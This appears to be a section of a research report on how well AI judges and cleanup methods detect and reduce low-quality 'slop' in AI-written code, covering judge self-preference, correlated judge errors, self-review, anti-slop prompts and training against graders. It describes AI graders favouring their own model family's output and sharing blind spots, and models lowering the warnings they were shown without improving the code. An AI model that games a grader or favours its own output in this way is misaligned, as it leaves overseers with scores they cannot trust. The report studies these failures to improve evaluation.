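A judge may score its own code higher than another model's because its code is better, so the gap alone doesn't establish self-preference. Suppose it gives its own functions an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the other model's 3.6. If experienced developers would give the two sets 4.4 and 3.5, the judge has understated its own functions' lead, scoring it at 0.6 points instead of 0.9.

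*Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore replaces the raw gap with the DBG score, which is the judge's score for its own answer minus a trusted "gold" judgment of the same answer. In the example, that is 4.2 − 4.4 = −0.2. When the scores are absolute, as they are here, a judge that overrates all code would also get a positive DBG score, so it helps to calculate the same difference for the other model's code. That difference is 3.6 − 3.5 = +0.1, so relative to the gold judgments, the judge is 0.3 points harsher on its own code than on the other model's.

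Trusted judgments are expensive, but a suitable experiment can do without them by comparing how different judges score the same author's work. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models answered 194 general prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families, with each pair shown in both orders. An answer got 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. No judge scored its own answers, so the study measures how much judges favor their own family.

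| Average points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family's judge, for its own family | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.543 | 0.497 |
| Family's judge, for the other families | 0.486 | 0.460 | 0.486 | 0.501 |
| Other judges, for this family | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.459 | 0.421 |
| Raw gap (own family minus other families) | 0.056 | 0.160 | 0.057 | −0.004 |
| Corrected gap (own judge minus other judges) | 0.034 | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.076 |

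The Qwen and Yi judges show exactly the same preference for their own families when measured against the other judges, which rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The raw gap makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair because it mostly tracked the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

The judges' corrected preference for answers from their own model family averages 6.7 percentage points. It hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues took account of human raters' choices on a subset of the answers, although the two raters agreed only moderately. Judges also gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' text. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring text that is more predictable to them, but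 doesn't prove it. The models are well out of date, and the results concern general text.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that more capable models often favored their own answers no less than weaker models did, and sometimes more. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. Asking for a separate verdict on each aspect of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

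This study also covers only general questions, and its labels came from models. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores from GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. If those two models favor the same kinds of answers as one of the judges, the pairs labeled equal may actually differ in quality. As a check, three human experts grouped the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

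### Self-preference on code

The best-known test on code found very little self-preference. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions were correct. The same eight models had written most of the functions, and human developers the rest. Verdicts and test results both count as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the bias coefficient is the difference between their averages:

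bias = (functions the judge accepts − functions that pass the tests) / (all functions)

A positive value means that the judge accepts too many functions, and a negative one too few. Zero doesn't mean that the judge is accurate, because wrongful acceptances and rejections can cancel out. These are the results for the two OpenAI judges on Java:

| Judge | Its own code | Code by the other GPT model | Code by six open models | Human code |
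|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.30 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.14 | −0.72 |

Of the eight models that Crupi and colleagues tested as judges, only GPT-4-turbo showed a statistically significant preference for its own code, and they classed the effect size as negligible. All eight are now far behind the strongest models.

The last column seems to show a large prejudice against human code, but most of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the functions. They kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests, so the coefficient for human code cannot rise above zero. In general, it depends on how often an author's code works:

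bias = (share that fails × acceptance rate for failing code) − (share that passes × rejection rate for passing code)

GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the failing Java functions and rejected 28% of the passing ones. A judge that applied these rates to every author would have a coefficient of 0.34 for an author whose code passes 20% of the time, 0.11 for one whose code passes half the time, and −0.28 for one whose code always passes. Because the coefficient falls as the pass rate rises, it may hide some self-preference. If GPT-4-turbo wrote better Java than the small open models, as seems likely, such a judge would have given its code a lower coefficient than theirs.

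GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of passing functions overall. This gap is not fully explained. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may look less natural to a model. Problem difficulty may also contribute, because the human solutions cover every problem, while the models' passing functions cover only problems that some model could solve. A fairer comparison would use working solutions to the same problems.

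*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) did compare solutions to the same problems, which were short Python exercises, but all the solutions came from models. Each model chose the better of two solutions, one of them its own, without being told who wrote them. The model that wrote the other solution and an outside model judged the same pairs. Self-preference stood out in one case, where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's solution in 64.2% of those pairs, 11.0 points less often than Claude did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the outside judge, chose it in 63.4%, 11.8 points less often. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek-V3 was almost the same (11.4 points) on pairs where both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

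Much of Claude's preference for its own code was a preference for documentation. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring (a description at the start of a function), Claude picked that one 84% of the time. It also picked the documented solution 76% of the time when other models had written both. It showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which was also documented. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type hints, and gave local variables neutral names, Claude's preference for its own code fell from 11.8 points to −1.1.

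The prompt had told the judges to disregard comments and formatting, so instructions alone may not prevent the problem. Removing the comments did prevent it in these exercises. Since a slop grader also has to judge comments, a team could ask it about the code's structure with the comments removed, then ask about the comments separately. The exercises are a limited test, since the models' solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines and GPT-5 was the only flagship model involved. GPT-5 showed no self-preference in the one pairing that included it.

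### Three judges with one blind spot

A grader's preference for code like its own distorts scores, but shared blind spots let defects through undetected. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 defects and three judges each miss 300 of them. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given defect is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so about 27 defects escape.

Now suppose that 200 defects are invisible to every judge, and that each judge independently misses 12.5% of the other 800. Each one still misses 200 + 100 = 300 defects, so in a test it looks exactly as good as before. But the number that escape all three is now:

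200 + 800 × 0.125³ ≈ 202

That is more than seven times as many. A fourth judge of the same kind would reduce the 27 to 8, but the 202 only to 200.

The team can't discover the gap by comparing the judges with one another. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the sizes of two catches and the number of animals that appear in both, and the same method can estimate the number of defects. In the example, two judges find 700 defects each and about 612 in common, so the estimate is 700 × 700 / 612.5 = 800, which leaves out the 200 defects that neither judge can detect.

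### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share many mistakes, at least on general questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

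A grader can appear to favour similar models because it shares their mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated most models weaker than the one that supplied the key, particularly those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched errors in the key. It also underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

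*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), found the same pattern with judges that read written answers. The study uses CAPA, which is calculated like kappa, to measure how similar two models are. Chance agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Observed agreement is based on the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose. Excluding models from the judge's own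 family would therefore not make a comparison fair to the remaining models.

More recent judges seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two answers, mostly to general prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

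Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For the three judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judgments. Ten judgments from small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

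The error correlation in the example with 1,000 defects is 0.58, nearly the same as what Hossain and colleagues measured. More generally, if three judges each miss 30% of the defects and every pair has an error correlation of 0.56, all three must miss between 115 and 208 of the same 1,000 defects, however the misses are distributed. Nobody has shown that the errors of maintainability judges are that strongly correlated, but the example is at least realistic.

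Errors in the labels could account for part of the measured correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. If judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the labels are wrong, each judge will seem to err on 7.7% of items, and the apparent errors of any two judges will have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely change their estimate for the ten weaker judgments, but such errors matter more when judges make few mistakes. Labels for code can also be wrong considerably more often than 3% of the time. Farrag's audit found defects in 79 of 424 supposedly correct programs.

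Disagreement between human raters could have a similar effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, which are a different kind of judge. It lists disagreement between raters as one possible cause, along with unstated conventions, similar training and overly literal readings of the criteria. Its data aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

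### Does another model find different errors?

The most direct evidence on software comes from Song's experiment, in which the reviewers saw only the texts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 between them (42.7%).

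The difference between the models helps explain this result, but GPT-5.4's ability may too. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a significant difference. The result also varies with the choice of runs, since Claude found 56 errors in one run but only 37 and 29 in the others. The two models also missed the same 65 errors, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would have both missed about 54.

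Only ten of the texts were code. On those, a fresh session of Claude had the highest F1 score (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, which had also seen the original request). The other models did better on documents. These results give no sign that Claude was especially likely to miss errors in its own code. But Claude had planted these errors deliberately, and a model may recognise a planted error more easily than one it would make unintentionally.

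Crupi and colleagues' results also suggest that tests with planted bugs may understate how often a judge misses the bugs models normally produce. They introduced small bugs into 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and each judge then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. Yet GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the failing Java functions that models had written without planted bugs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers planted bugs only in functions that both judges had assessed correctly. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, so it caught some of the planted bugs through a general tendency to reject code.

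### Can a model correct its own work?

A model may be able to recognise a mistake that it couldn't avoid, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, checking whether version 1 calls `normalize_email` is easier than remembering, while writing a function, that such a helper might exist. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this difference limits their argument.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested self-review on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions. In a separate step, a reviewer read the problem and the draft and returned a final program, without running any code. The table shows how many final programs passed the tests, with the number of drafts that the reviewer fixed or broke:

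| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so most were not mistakes it was permanently unable to recognize. Claude made no net repairs, perhaps because it had already checked its drafts more thoroughly, having taken more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write them. Using a different model as the reviewer did not in itself help. When the weaker author reviewed the stronger author's code, it broke more than four times as many programs as it fixed, sometimes by replacing a working solution with a new one.

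The experiment didn't test whether GPT-5.5 would do better by solving the problem again without seeing its draft, so some of the improvement may come from a second attempt rather than from review. At least one "fix" by Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the program from running. Stronger models than these two are now available. A reviewer that rewrites working code may also introduce slop, which the tests wouldn't detect because Xiang and colleagues measured only correctness.

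A fresh session might help because the reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which it wrote and defended the code. Song's evidence for this is weak. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewer in the original session had also seen the request, so the comparison changes two things. Xiang and colleagues' reviewers all worked in a separate step, so their results can't show whether the separation made a difference.

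A fresh session still uses the same model, with the same training. It can remove the model's reluctance to abandon an earlier decision, but it is unlikely to give the model a habit of searching for helper functions.

### Adding a different kind of grader

*The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper that argues for replacing human inspection with agents, concedes that the author and reviewer may have the same blind spots if they come from the same model family. It proposes requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before a change goes through. This would stop any defect that at least one agent notices, but it would also cause more false alarms. The 202 defects in the example above would still get through because all three judges approve them.

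Mixing strong and weak judges adds variety, but the weak ones can outvote the strong. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the others.

Low correlation between judges' votes isn't always a good sign either. In one simulation, Hossain and colleagues changed the labels so that the judges most prone to position bias would often lead the majority to the wrong answer. The correlation fell from 0.22 before the change to 0.07 on the worst-affected data, so the judges looked more independent even though their majority had become less reliable.

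Judges can also miss the same problem because they receive the same input. If all three see only the changed lines, none can find the helper that version 1 duplicates, even if they were trained differently. Letting one of them search the repository might help, but replacing it with a model from another company wouldn't.

Tests and static measures fail for different reasons than model judges do, so even a weak one can be valuable. Suppose a static tool finds only 40% of all defects, but also finds 40% of the 202 that all three judges miss. It would cut those 202 to about 121, while a fourth judge that is much better than the tool overall would remove only one or two. The benefit depends entirely on whether the tool can find the defects that the judges miss. A clone detector would find an exact copy of a block that every judge had overlooked, but SlopCodeBench's detector would miss the rewritten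 rule in version 1.

Tests are a much less independent check on code when the same model writes both, because it may build the same misunderstanding into each. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, tests that an agent wrote and ran were no better for choosing patches than a judge that only read the patch. Making a realistic later change to the code, as in Patel and colleagues' experiment, is a more relevant check of maintainability than any test of current behaviour.

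None of these studies measured how many maintainability defects get past model judges, tests and static measures combined. A team can estimate this for its own project by having maintainers read a random sample of the changes that every grader approved. Kim and colleagues similarly advise checking each pairing of judge and author model against trusted answers, since a judge may be accurate on one model's output and lenient on another's. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if maintainers find no serious problem in 100 approved changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

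## Does asking AI to clean up code reduce slop?

A developer can try to reduce slop while an agent writes code, by giving it instructions or making it plan first. They can also clean the code afterwards, with a reviewer, a separate cleanup pass or warnings from static tools. Whether these methods seem to work depends on how one measures improvement. If a static tool flags the needless emptiness check in version 1 of the e-mail function and a model deletes it, the tool's next report will be clean, but the second copy of the tidying rule will still be there.

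### Telling an agent not to write slop

Orlanski and colleagues ran SlopCodeBench with three prompts. The ordinary one tells the agent only to implement the specification and keep track of its dependencies. The "anti-slop" prompt adds a list of things to minimise, such as abnormal defensive checks, variables used only once, comments a human wouldn't write, trivial wrappers and heavy nesting. It also forbids "god functions", which do nearly everything. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then refactor it. It also includes most of the anti-slop list, so its results don't show the effect of planning alone.

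| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Core tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% | $0.90 |
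| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 27% to 36%. With GPT 5.5, it brought both close to or below the averages for human repositories (0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity). The plan-first prompt reduced them less, perhaps because it doesn't forbid god functions. The two prompts raised costs by about 12% on average.

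GPT 5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, 18 of the 196 instead of 29. That may exaggerate the harm, because each checkpoint repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make several checkpoints fail. If we count only each checkpoint's new tests, the share of checkpoints GPT 5.5 solved fell from 28.1% to 24.0%, while GPT 5.4's share rose from 23.5% to 25.5%. Agents' results vary a lot between runs, so the prompt may not harm correctness at all, but there is no sign that it helps.

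The paper used static measures to assess the improvement in quality, and no developers rated the code. These measures detect much of what the prompt forbids. For example, single-use variables and unnecessary checks appear in both the prompt and the paper's description of verbose code. An agent that followed the prompt would therefore score better even if developers found its code no easier to read.

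The benchmark indirectly tests whether the cleaner code was easier to change, because each agent had to extend its own program. If it was much easier, the anti-slop runs should have passed more tests or cost less. Instead, they passed the core tests slightly less often and cost more. This is only weak evidence against the prompt, since following its rules takes extra work at every checkpoint.

Code also kept getting worse as the agents extended it, except with GPT 5.4 under the anti-slop prompt. But starting with better code still helps. With the ordinary prompt, erosion rose by about 0.026 per checkpoint across all the models, so GPT 5.5's reduction of 0.28 would offset more than ten checkpoints of such growth, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

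The prompt probably also explains most of the gap between MiniMax M2.7's two erosion scores on the benchmark's leaderboard, more than the harness does. The run with the lower score, in Claude Code, solved the same share of checkpoints as the paper's anti-slop run in that harness, which suggests it used the anti-slop prompt. With the ordinary prompt in Claude Code, MiniMax's erosion score was 0.73, nearly as high as in OpenCode.

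### Do these methods beat trying again?

Many cleanup methods call a model several times, and asking it for several ordinary attempts might work as well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving AI-generated code and found that few had compared the two approaches. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Among results where a method improved its target, nearly three in ten did not report its effect on correctness.

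Kadam then tested ten of the methods on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, mostly using small programming tasks. Kadam mainly compared them with "best of four", in which the model writes four answers and gets no feedback on them. A program discards any that fail the task's example tests, then selects the remaining answer with the lowest weighted count of warnings from static tools.

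These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Every method except the single answer could use up to four model calls, or up to four complete agent runs in the last column, which covers long tasks in real repositories.

| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Model judge's score (1–5) | Repository tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.30 | 75.2% |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 | 7.5 | 4.42 | 71.8% |
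| Plan first | 18.7 | 7.3 | 4.59 | 68.2% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 20.5 | 7.5 | 4.31 | 68.5% |
| Separate reviewer with a rubric | 17.8 | 7.0 | 4.47 | 76.6% |
| Feedback from static tools | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.53 | 66.2% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.73 | 71.9% |

Feedback from static tools leaves by far the fewest issues. In each round, the model receives up to three warnings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, and its revision is kept only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. Compared with a single answer, this left 61% to 64% fewer maintainability issues on all four models. But the final count comes from SonarQube, which also includes those three tools' reports, so the result mostly shows that a model can remove the warnings it was told about.

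Other measures showed much less improvement. The static-tool method hardly changed cognitive complexity. The model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, preferred the static-tool code to a single answer on three of the four models, but preferred the best-of-four code on all four. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the static-tool code below the best-of-four code on three models and never above it.

The static tools don't compute complexity, the first judge's score or the two tests of whether code both works and is secure. On these four measures, best of four was not significantly worse than the quality instruction, planning, self-criticism or the separate reviewer in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons with each. The separate reviewer, which was the same model in a fresh context, did produce significantly simpler code than best of four on two models.

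Human ratings did not differ clearly between the methods. Kadam rated 440 answers for readability and maintainability without knowing which method had produced them, and a colleague rated 383 of the same answers. On a five-point scale, each method's average was within 0.19 points of the average for best of four, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Any of the methods could still have a modest advantage, and the comparison doesn't show whether people preferred any of the code to a model's first answer.

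The comparison slightly favored best of four, because the methods that revise code in rounds could stop early and used on average only about 60% of their allowed calls. The budget also limits calls, not tokens. Still, when Kadam raised the limit to eight and sixteen calls, feedback from static tools remained the only method in the table that beat repeated sampling on issue counts.

Some of these methods may also make models less likely to complete a task correctly, as the last column of the table shows. Planning, self-criticism and static-tool feedback each reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success on repository tasks by about 7 to 9 percentage points, slightly more than the margin of error. The differences for the other three models were not significant. On recent programming contests, which the models could not have seen in training, no method significantly changed correctness for any of the four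 models.

Kadam also compared 66 published methods on Gemma 4 31B, after checking most of the implementations against the original papers' results. By simple averages, 51 did better than a single answer. Compared with repeated sampling, only one did better on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as expected by chance, and 22 did significantly worse. The fifteen methods aimed at readability and maintainability added at most 1.35 points to a single answer's score on Pylint's ten-point scale.

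### Why did one prompt work and the other fail?

In Kadam's most surprising result, a quality instruction raised maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines on the four models when there was only one call, and so no choice among several answers. It also made the answers 9% to 14% longer. Asking for a plan increased the issues too. The judges' scores and cognitive complexity hardly changed, so the instruction may not have made the code noticeably harder to read, but it did not reduce slop.

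That seems to contradict the large improvements in SlopCodeBench. One possible explanation is that the anti-slop prompt is more specific. Kadam's instruction asks for a general quality, such as maintainability, without defining it. The anti-slop prompt lists particular habits to avoid, many of which the benchmark's measures count. A model told only to make code "maintainable" may add documentation, checks and helper functions, which the anti-slop prompt discourages.

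The experiments also started from different prompts. The maintainability tasks in Kadam's test already stated a quality requirement, so the added instruction repeated it, whereas SlopCodeBench's ordinary prompt doesn't mention quality. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both prompts to the same agent, then having all the code graded with both sets of tools and by developers who haven't seen either prompt.

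### Cleaning the same file five times

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly refactors the same code, changing its structure without changing what it does. They gave 230 Java files from a well-kept educational repository to GPT-5.1 with the instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability." They then fed each result back with the same instruction, five times in all.

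These files needed little work, but GPT-5.1 left only 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round. The share of unchanged lines rose to 76% in the second round and 92% in the fifth. The average file grew from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73, and from three methods to six. Comments within the code almost disappeared. Some of these may have been clutter, but others may have explained why the code does something unusual, which a reader can't work out from the code alone.

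The changes settled down, even from quite different starting points. Peitek and colleagues made two more versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. After five rounds, the three versions had become similar in structure. GPT-5.1's edits evidently follow a consistent standard of readability, though developers may not share it.

When the prompt stressed naming, GPT-5.1 kept renaming things, and renames affected about a fifth of the lines even in late rounds. Each request was independent, so the model had no record that it had replaced one reasonable name with another in the previous round and was now changing it back. On a team, a reviewer has to read each of these changes.

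Peitek and colleagues did not measure whether the code became more readable, although their spot checks left a good impression. Static measures would give conflicting results. The code would be worse by line count, since the files grew by about a quarter, but erosion would tend to improve because GPT-5.1 split long methods into shorter ones. Someone evaluating a cleanup tool could therefore report success or failure on the same files by choosing the measure.

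Repeated improvement can also remove code that matters. Kadam cites an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly "improved" ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6% after five rounds. In another study, adding a static-analysis check between rounds raised the rate of hidden security problems from 12.5% to 20.8%, because its rules didn't detect when defensive code was removed. Prompting an agent to delete unnecessary checks carries the same risk if the agent can't tell which checks are necessary.

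### Does cleaned code still do the same thing?

Tests are the usual safeguard. Peitek and colleagues could run existing tests for 154 of their files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The failures typically involved unusual cases such as empty input, and a later round sometimes repaired them. The small drop is reassuring, but the pass rate is measured over individual tests, so the share of files with a new bug can be considerably higher. A file with twenty tests that breaks on empty input may fail only one of them.

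Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used a stricter check called differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new code on automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. They used 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each longer program, and counted even one different output as a change in behaviour. They instructed six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-Coder, to simplify Python code or make it faster, and let them return it unchanged if they found no safe improvement.

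Between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed what the code did, depending on the model. The rate was about 26% for both simplification and optimisation. GPT-4o did best overall, but its simplifications changed the behaviour of 8.5% of the short functions in one set and 20.2% of the longer programs in another. These figures leave out refactorings that didn't compile or took too long to run.

Existing tests missed 202 of the 933 refactorings that had changed behaviour. If all 2,605 equivalent refactorings pass, a developer who accepts every cleanup that passes the tests would accept 2,807, of which 202, or about 7%, are faulty. The set with 21 tests per problem missed slightly more of the changes than the set with three, perhaps because many of its tests exercise the same parts of the code.

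All six models are far behind today's best, so the rates are probably much lower now. A difference in behaviour also isn't always a fault. The two versions of the e-mail function give the same result for any list of users. But if the users come from a Python generator, which produces items one at a time and has no length, version 1 crashes and version 2 works. A strict comparison would count that as changed behaviour, though few developers would object.

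A cleanup should leave the code's behaviour unchanged, though unchanged behaviour doesn't show that a reviewer was wrong to call the code slop. Differential fuzzing can test for changes in behaviour, but it is harder to use on code that writes to a database or calls other services, because somebody first has to work out which inputs are valid and which effects to compare.

### Cleanup as a separate job

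Small files are an easy case, because much of the slop in a real project comes from how its files fit together. The *RepoClean* (2026) benchmark tests agents on 200 tasks, taken from the histories of 34 Python projects, that require finding and removing obsolete code. The agents struggled to do this safely, and they did not consistently remove code that their own bug fixes had made unnecessary. The benchmark uses each project's tests to check that the program still works, so it may miss damage that the tests don't cover.

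Agents tend to pick easy refactorings when they can choose their own. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites work by Horikawa and colleagues showing that agents' refactoring commits are mostly superficial edits, such as renaming variables, and less often structural changes, such as splitting up a long function. Agents are also less reliable at harder refactorings. In a Java benchmark that Kadam cites, a Codex agent succeeded on 39.4% of refactorings that combined several changes. In another benchmark, at most 70% of agents' valid changes improved some quality other than correctness without breaking the program.

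Developers seem to have adapted by deciding on the structure themselves, or at least by keeping each job small. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) studied what well-known developers have written about how they work. Peter Steinberger leaves all refactoring to agents, including the removal of duplicated and dead code. Mitchell Hashimoto restructured some code by hand, then had an agent update everything that depended on it. This gives the agent a finished design, so it doesn't have to judge what good structure would be.

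In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), nine of twenty interviewed developers said they restricted which files or parts of a project the AI could change. One repeatedly reviewed the agent's plan for missing requirements and wrong assumptions before letting it write any code. In the experiments above, no person checked the plan. These are developers' own accounts of their work and don't show that either practice reduces slop.

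None of these studies tests the cleanup commands built into coding agents. A fair test would compare them with an ordinary second attempt, because rereading and revising the code adds computing time that the first version didn't get.

### Is cleaned code easier to change?

Like Patel and colleagues' experiment, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested how easily agents could change existing code, but it compared cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same repositories. Two of its cases had opposite results, although the cleanup pipeline had dealt with an oversized piece of code in both.

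The first task was to add information to the output of BCEL, a Java library that works with compiled programs. The cleanup had replaced two very long functions with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. Agents working on the cleaned code could search for the right helper by name instead of reading a 250-line list of cases. They used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and edited 31% fewer lines than agents working on the original code.

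In the second case, agents had to limit the number of active jobs in a system called Genie. The cleanup had moved some of the surrounding code into helpers but left the central logic unchanged, so the agents had more code to read and the part they needed was no easier to find.

These cases show why a static measure can be a poor way to judge cleanup, but not how often cleanup helps, because the study picked them as extremes. Erosion can fall in both cases, since adding small functions is enough to lower it. A grader using erosion would then report an improvement in Genie that would not help the next agent to work on it.

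## What happens when models are trained to satisfy a slop grader?

Prompts and cleanup passes leave the model unchanged, but a company that trains models can also reward a model for writing code that a slop grader rates as good. Cognition's *SWE-1.5* describes a coding model trained to write less verbose code with fewer unnecessary error handlers, and Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a similar effort. Both are companies' accounts of their own products.

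Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise for it. Sebastian raised this danger about line counts, but it applies to every slop grader in this report.

### From a score to a training signal

In the simplest method, the model writes several candidates and the grader picks the best. This doesn't change the model, though a developer can also keep the winners as training examples.

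Another method uses preference pairs. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, took 10,000 programming instructions and collected four answers to each from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated every answer from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities, such as readability or coding style. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to an instruction then formed a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by increasing this margin:

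margin = log(new / old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new / old probability of the rejected answer)

If training doubles the probability of version 2 of the e-mail function and halves that of version 1, the margin is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. The pair shows only which version was preferred, so the model may learn that version's structure, length or comments.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one request, the grader scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. *PrismaCoder* (2026) does this with rubric scores for code that produces visual output. The strength of the push on each answer is:

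push = (answer's score − group average) / group's standard deviation

Suppose three answers resemble version 1 and score 0.5 on the rubric for the e-mail function, while the fourth resembles version 2 and scores 1. The pushes are −0.58 for each of the three and +1.73 for the fourth. If the scores were 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the pushes would be practically the same. So when the answers are about equally good, training can push hard towards whatever trivial difference the judge happened to reward. If none of the four calls the existing helper, the criterion about the helper lowers all their scores equally, and the model learns nothing from it.

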